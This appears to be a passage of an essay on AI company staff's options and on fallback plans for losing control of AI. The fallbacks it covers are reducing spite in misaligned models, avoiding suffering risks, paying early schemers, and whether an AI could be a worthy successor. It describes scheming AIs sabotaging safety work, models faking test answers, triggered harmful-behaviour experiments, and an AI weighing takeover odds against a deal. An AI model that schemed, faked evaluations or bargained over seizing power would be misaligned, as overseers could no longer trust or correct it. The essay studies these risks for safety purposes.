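An employee's position is closer to George's than a founder's is, because the job already exists and somebody will fill it. If an engineer who trains models resigns and the company replaces her within three months, it has lost three months of one person's work. A safety researcher's resignation may be a larger loss, because a company that cares little about safety might not replace him, or might hire someone who asks fewer questions.

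Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, considers what ten employees could do in a company that is in a hurry and doesn't take the danger of misaligned AI very seriously. They could gather evidence of risk, put safety measures in place and do alignment research, some of which other companies could use. Their work would have to be cheap, need little computing power and cause colleagues almost no trouble, so that letting them continue was easier than firing them. Shlegeris thinks they could still reduce the risk substantially.

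People with experience of large AI companies have doubted this. Ten people in a thousand are 1% of the staff, and estimates of the share of computing power they might get have ranged from 0.3% to 3%, or $30 million to $300 million a year at a company that spends $10 billion on computing. The more serious objection is that nearly every useful safety measure makes someone's job harder. One exception may be reviewing afterwards what the company's own AI agents did, which needn't slow anybody down. Ten people might achieve a lot if they had political skill and a good list of such measures, but a random ten probably wouldn't.

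Employees of a company that does care can measure it against the plan in Josh Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025). In that plan, a responsible developer keeps scaling until AI is noticeably speeding up AI research. Until then, it puts most of its safety effort into preparation, such as warning the public, tightening security and getting ready to have AI do safety research. After that, it hands the work to AI systems it has good reason to trust, helps secure a long coordinated pause, or gives up its own position if neither is possible. Anthropic says its models already speed up its research, so on Clymer's plan the time for preparation is running out. An employee there could fairly ask which of these three options the company is ready to take.

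Resigning in public can attract attention that an internal memo would not. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, quit in September because he thought there was a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. When a television interviewer asked Amodei about that danger, Amodei said Coxon hadn't mainly been worried about Anthropic. Soares notes that Coxon rejected this account almost immediately. "We Must Pace the Frontier" appeared in the same week as the resignation. Siddiqui links OpenAI's more cautious tone to resignations and warnings from former researchers, and also to the agents' break-ins. Nobody can separate these causes, but the timing suggests that resignations achieve something.

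A person can resign in protest only once and loses access to new evidence by doing it, whereas someone who stays can still leave later. But leaving will be harder next year, when there will be more shares to vest and more colleagues to disappoint. Anyone who stays to keep that option open should write down now what would make them leave, and show it to a friend outside the company.

Researchers can also speak out without leaving. If a dozen respected researchers said publicly that they would welcome a pause binding everyone, they might influence politicians more than one resignation would, because their statements would show that the worry is common among people still building the systems. They should get legal advice first. Until 2024, OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned.

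### When steering has become taking part

A company that builds superintelligence in order to steer it should be able to name decisions that a less careful company would have made differently, such as a delay that lost it money and wasn't forced by an accident, or a safety finding that changed a launch date. If the best examples are all years old, or if every delay ended on the day a rival released something, the company is probably just competing.

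Some other signs are visible from outside:

- The company cites competitors as the reason for each new model but won't say whether it would accept a halt that bound them all.
- Commitments get weaker shortly before they would have started to bind.
- Evaluators lose access, or can no longer publish what they find.
- The lead keeps growing and the conditions for spending it stay vague.
- The company asks for regulation in essays while its lobbyists oppose the bills that contain it.

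Staff can see more than outsiders, including whether colleagues who raise problems get promoted or moved aside, how much of the promised computing power the safety team received, and whether anyone has rehearsed stopping a training run that was going well. If a safety researcher can't think of anything the company did differently last year because of her work, it may employ her for her reputation rather than her advice.

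## Fallbacks for the case in which no human keeps control

Bargaining for access to superintelligence and building it oneself both assume that somebody can control it. Some researchers also plan for the case where nobody can, and ask which kinds of uncontrolled AI would be least bad.

Let L be the chance of losing control, H the average value of the outcomes in which people keep it, and U the average value of those in which they don't. The future is then worth:

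(1 − L) × H + L × U = H − L × (H − U)

People can raise the expected value of the future by making humans less likely to lose control or by improving the outcome if they do. Suppose the outcome is 40 points worse if humans lose control, and the chance of that is 40%, which is within the range of Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk. Improving that worse outcome by 5 points then raises the expected value by 2 points, as much as cutting the chance of losing control by five percentage points. For someone who puts that chance at 5%, the same improvement adds only a quarter of a point.

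Some uncontrolled outcomes could also be much worse than extinction. If 1% of uncontrolled outcomes scored −1,000 instead of 0, U would fall by 10 points, and halving the chance of those outcomes would raise it by 5. A planner who accepts figures like these should work on the rare worst cases first, but that conclusion depends almost entirely on a number that nobody can measure.

### Making a misaligned AI less hostile

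In Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), Lukas Finnveden looks for traits that would make a misaligned AI less dangerous to others. He most wants it to lack spite, meaning a desire to frustrate others' wishes as an end in itself. If such an AI had a good chance of taking over but people could still fight back, the two sides might reach a settlement they both preferred to conflict. He is also interested in how an AI makes decisions. On some theories, an agent should cooperate with distant strangers who reason as it does, because its own choice is evidence of theirs.

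Another useful trait would be a slight concern for humans. An AI with plans for the whole universe would lose almost nothing by leaving people the solar system, so even a weak preference might be enough to save them.

To give AI systems such traits, researchers would study how training affects behaviour it doesn't directly target, then choose the methods that tend to produce good results. A system trained only on zero-sum games may be more likely to become spiteful than one also trained on cooperative games. As a last resort, a developer could train several models and deploy the one that does best in tests. Finnveden calls this a "hail-mary effort", partly because the models might recognise the tests and fake their answers.

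The plan works only if these traits are easier to instil than a willingness to accept correction, which by assumption the developers have already failed to instil. The traits must also last once the AI no longer answers to anyone, a situation that nobody can rehearse. Finnveden doubts that the effects of ordinary fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) would carry over to that situation.

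There has been one small test of the general idea, which Stastny (2025) describes in *Plan B*. He and his colleagues trained models to misbehave in one special circumstance, then tried to soften the misbehaviour without recreating that circumstance. They first taught GPT-3.5 to reply "MEOW MEOW MEOW" and later trained it to write in lowercase. In one version, about half of the meows then came out in lowercase, but the model also wrote everything else in lowercase.

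The main experiment used three open models that the team had trained to help with dangerous requests in the special circumstance. Ordinary safety training, which taught the models to prefer refusing over helping, changed almost nothing. The team then also trained the models to prefer a useless answer over a useful one. This greatly reduced the most harmful answers, though some remained. The models also became slightly less likely to refuse dangerous requests in general, but the extra answers were rarely useful.

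Stastny argues that developers might be able to change a misaligned system this much and still be unable to align it fully, because a scheming AI may have only a vague idea of its long-term aims, so training might shift details that it has no reason to protect. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show it, because the researchers introduced the misbehaviour themselves and the models had no long-term plans. The researchers also didn't try to reduce spite. Stastny is very uncertain which traits would be good to instil, and unsure whether the result supports backup plans or is an early sign that full alignment is possible.

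### Avoiding vast suffering first

Some people think the worst possibility is that AI creates suffering on an enormous scale. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) calls this a suffering risk. *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) proposes "fail-safe" measures to limit the suffering if control fails. Gloor thinks avoiding the worst outcomes may be much easier than getting everything right, and that people with very different values could support trying to avoid them.

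An AI with no interest in suffering could still cause it. It might carry out its plans by running huge numbers of worker programs, some of them able to suffer. To learn what aliens are like, it might simulate the evolution of life in enough detail that the simulated animals feel pain. Or it might fight other AIs over resources.

Gloor also worries that a near miss, in which developers almost succeed at alignment, could be worse than failure. An AI might aim to fill the universe with happy creatures but be slightly wrong about what makes them happy, and so create vast numbers of miserable ones. An AI that cared only about paperclips would have no reason to create any creatures for their own sake.

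Finnveden hopes that an AI might care slightly about humans, but it might care in a distorted way. He wants it to care about people getting what they want by their own standards, which leaves less room for mistakes than a fixed description of happiness. Removing spite from the AI still seems safer, because it doesn't require describing a good life.

Gloor proposes several measures:

- Researchers should work first on the ways of giving an AI values that would do the least harm if they failed.
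- They should also concentrate on the types of AI whose failures would be worst.
- Developers could add a simple backup goal that takes over if the main one fails certain safety checks.
- Researchers who don't expect their experiments to lead to superintelligence could give their systems a harmless dummy goal, in case they are wrong.

The backup goal works only if the checks detect the failure and the AI hasn't already found a way to keep its main goal. The dummy goal requires cooperation from researchers who see little danger. A later article, *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, calls the approach mostly theoretical so far. The approach is also hard to test because no one knows which programs, if any, can suffer.

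### Paying an AI to cooperate

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, from June 2025, suggests paying schemers, misaligned AIs that secretly work against their developers, to help prevent a takeover by later ones. An early schemer has at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Its developers will soon replace it, probably with a system that doesn't share its aims, so it has few good alternatives to a deal.

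The developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI would reveal evidence of its own misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and report security flaws it knows about. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for judging whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The AI could then spend the money on anything harmless.

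Suppose an AI values every share of the future's resources equally. It has a chance p of taking everything and gets nothing if it fails. If it thinks people will keep their promise with probability c, it should accept a share r when:

c × r > p

If c is 20%, an AI with a 1% chance of taking over must be offered more than 5% of the future. Even the whole future wouldn't be enough for an AI with a 50% chance.

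The result is very different if a tiny share gives the AI most of what it wants. If that share gives it 90% of the satisfaction it could ever have, the promise is worth 18% of that maximum, so the AI should cooperate unless its chance of taking over is above 18%. A comment on *Making deals with early schemers* calls the case for deals extremely strong because such AIs would be "super cheap" to buy off.

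Gloor gives a reason to fear the same easily satisfied AIs. An AI that cares about protecting a single paperclip has nearly all its resources left over for simulations and other computations that might involve suffering, whereas one that wants as many paperclips as possible would be reluctant to divert resources from making them. Gloor concedes that easily satisfied AIs may also be easier to compromise with. A deal could ban computations that might cause suffering, but people would have little ability to enforce the ban after losing control.

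A company has no right to give away even 5% of the future. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that people alive today can't bind later generations, and puts the chance that there is a large and obvious range of acceptable deals below 80%. If AI improves quickly, there may also be only a short period when an AI is capable enough to be worth making a deal with but not yet so powerful that it has no reason to accept one. The taxonomy therefore favours small deals that both sides can complete and check soon. The best thing to ask an AI for may be evidence of misalignment, because researchers can verify it immediately, while a promise never to seize power is much harder to check.

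An AI would have good reason to doubt any offer from people. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* notes that people have a lot of control over what an AI sees and routinely lie to AIs in tests. A comment on *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AI* adds that they can also wipe an AI's memory and rerun the conversation, already knowing what it is willing to reveal.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* suggests that companies state in advance when they will be honest with their models. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, companies would label genuine offers with a mark they never use in tests, and would compensate AIs when safety tests require deceiving them. The policy works only if the AI believes the company follows it, and some useful tests depend on deception.

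Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, would go further and let AIs own property and make contracts, as companies can. Courts could then enforce a deal with an AI. But an AI that can spend money as it likes could use it to help take over, so governments should be reluctant to grant these rights until they can tell what the AI is trying to do.

Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, who works on AI welfare at Anthropic, tested a small deal with the model Claude 3 Opus. They let it object to tasks instead of lying to the experimenters, and in some cases they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Transformer reports that Claude took the offer more than 75% of the time and that the researchers donated $4,000. But the money made no more difference than the chance to take an objection to Fish. The test shows that a model may respond to an offer, but it doesn't show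 that payment is what matters. Claude 3 Opus was also not known to be a schemer with plans to protect.

Payment could also encourage the behaviour that developers want to uncover. If a company pays $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, a model might learn to scheme and save the evidence to sell. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* instead proposes satisfying an AI's easily met preferences outright. It compares an AI to a dog that works for food. A hungry dog obeys while the trainer is watching, but may go looking for spilled food when out of sight. Feeding the dog first removes that temptation, but leaves the trainer with less to bargain with.

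### Whether an AI could be a worthy successor

The value of an uncontrolled outcome also depends on what the AI does with the rest of the universe. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked when people should be happy to hand the universe over to an AI that doesn't share their aims. He would count an AI as a good successor only if he preferred putting it in charge to a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If aligned AI scores 100 and extinction 0, a good successor has to score more than 90.

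Christiano guessed that good successors might recover a quarter of the value lost by building unaligned AI, but he said further thought could move that figure to zero or above 90%. He argued partly from the golden rule, since we would want aliens in our position to be generous to us. Forethought describes a version in which people would simulate AIs that face the same choice about handing power to their own creations, and favour those that acted cooperatively. Finnveden calls this "incredibly complicated", and no government could use it as a plan today.

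Others are more hopeful about unaligned AI in general. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that people rate the value of such AI so low because they picture a system that turns everything into paperclips. It adds that real systems might be conscious, perhaps more so than humans, and that most humans don't try to maximise everyone's welfare either. The criticism of the stereotype is fair, but it shows only that the value of unaligned AI is uncertain.

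Christiano also argued that an AI may deserve kind treatment without having aims that deserve to shape the future, though the two questions are easy to confuse. He thought that comparing AIs to a profit-maximising company spreading across the galaxy was as reasonable as comparing them to our children, as optimists do. Developers may also learn to make an AI seem sympathetic whatever its aims are.

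The opposing view is that permanently losing control would be a catastrophe even if some people lived on in comfort. Nick Bostrom's standard definition of existential catastrophe includes the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential as well as extinction. If an AI took everything except one solar system, someone who gives full weight to future lives would think nearly everything had been lost, while someone who cares mainly about people alive today would think rather little had been. But even comfortable survivors would have access to resources without control over them.

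I think the second view is closer to right about what people should aim for, because nobody yet knows how to recognise a good successor and the choice can't be undone. Similarly, Christiano himself strongly preferred aligned AI because it would give people time to think before deciding. Most people on both sides could still agree that comfortable survival is better than extinction, and extinction better than vast suffering. That agreement is enough to justify some of Finnveden's and Gloor's research.

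### Whether the work becomes an excuse for haste

A company in a hurry could cite any of these plans as a reason to take a larger risk. Christiano was a little afraid of the successor question because it might give people an excuse to hope for the best, and Gloor warned that his proposals must not speed up AI development. The evidence that fallbacks weaken the main effort is mixed, but even a small effect could matter here.

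In the opening example, a backup plan that raised U by 5 points would do net harm if it also raised the chance of losing control from 40% to more than about 46%. For someone who puts the initial chance at 5%, an increase of 0.7 percentage points would be too much. These figures assume that the plan works. If it has a one-in-five chance of raising U by 5 points, the chance of losing control can rise from 40% by only about one percentage point before the plan does more harm than good.

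Much of the research on fallbacks is useful even if people keep control. Less spiteful models are better either way, and evidence of scheming that a company obtains through a deal with one model could persuade the company to delay the next. Developers can also reduce the risk that backup plans are used to justify an unsafe release by requiring each model to be safe enough without them. A regulator could require the same, and refuse to accept a promise of a gentler takeover as a safeguard.
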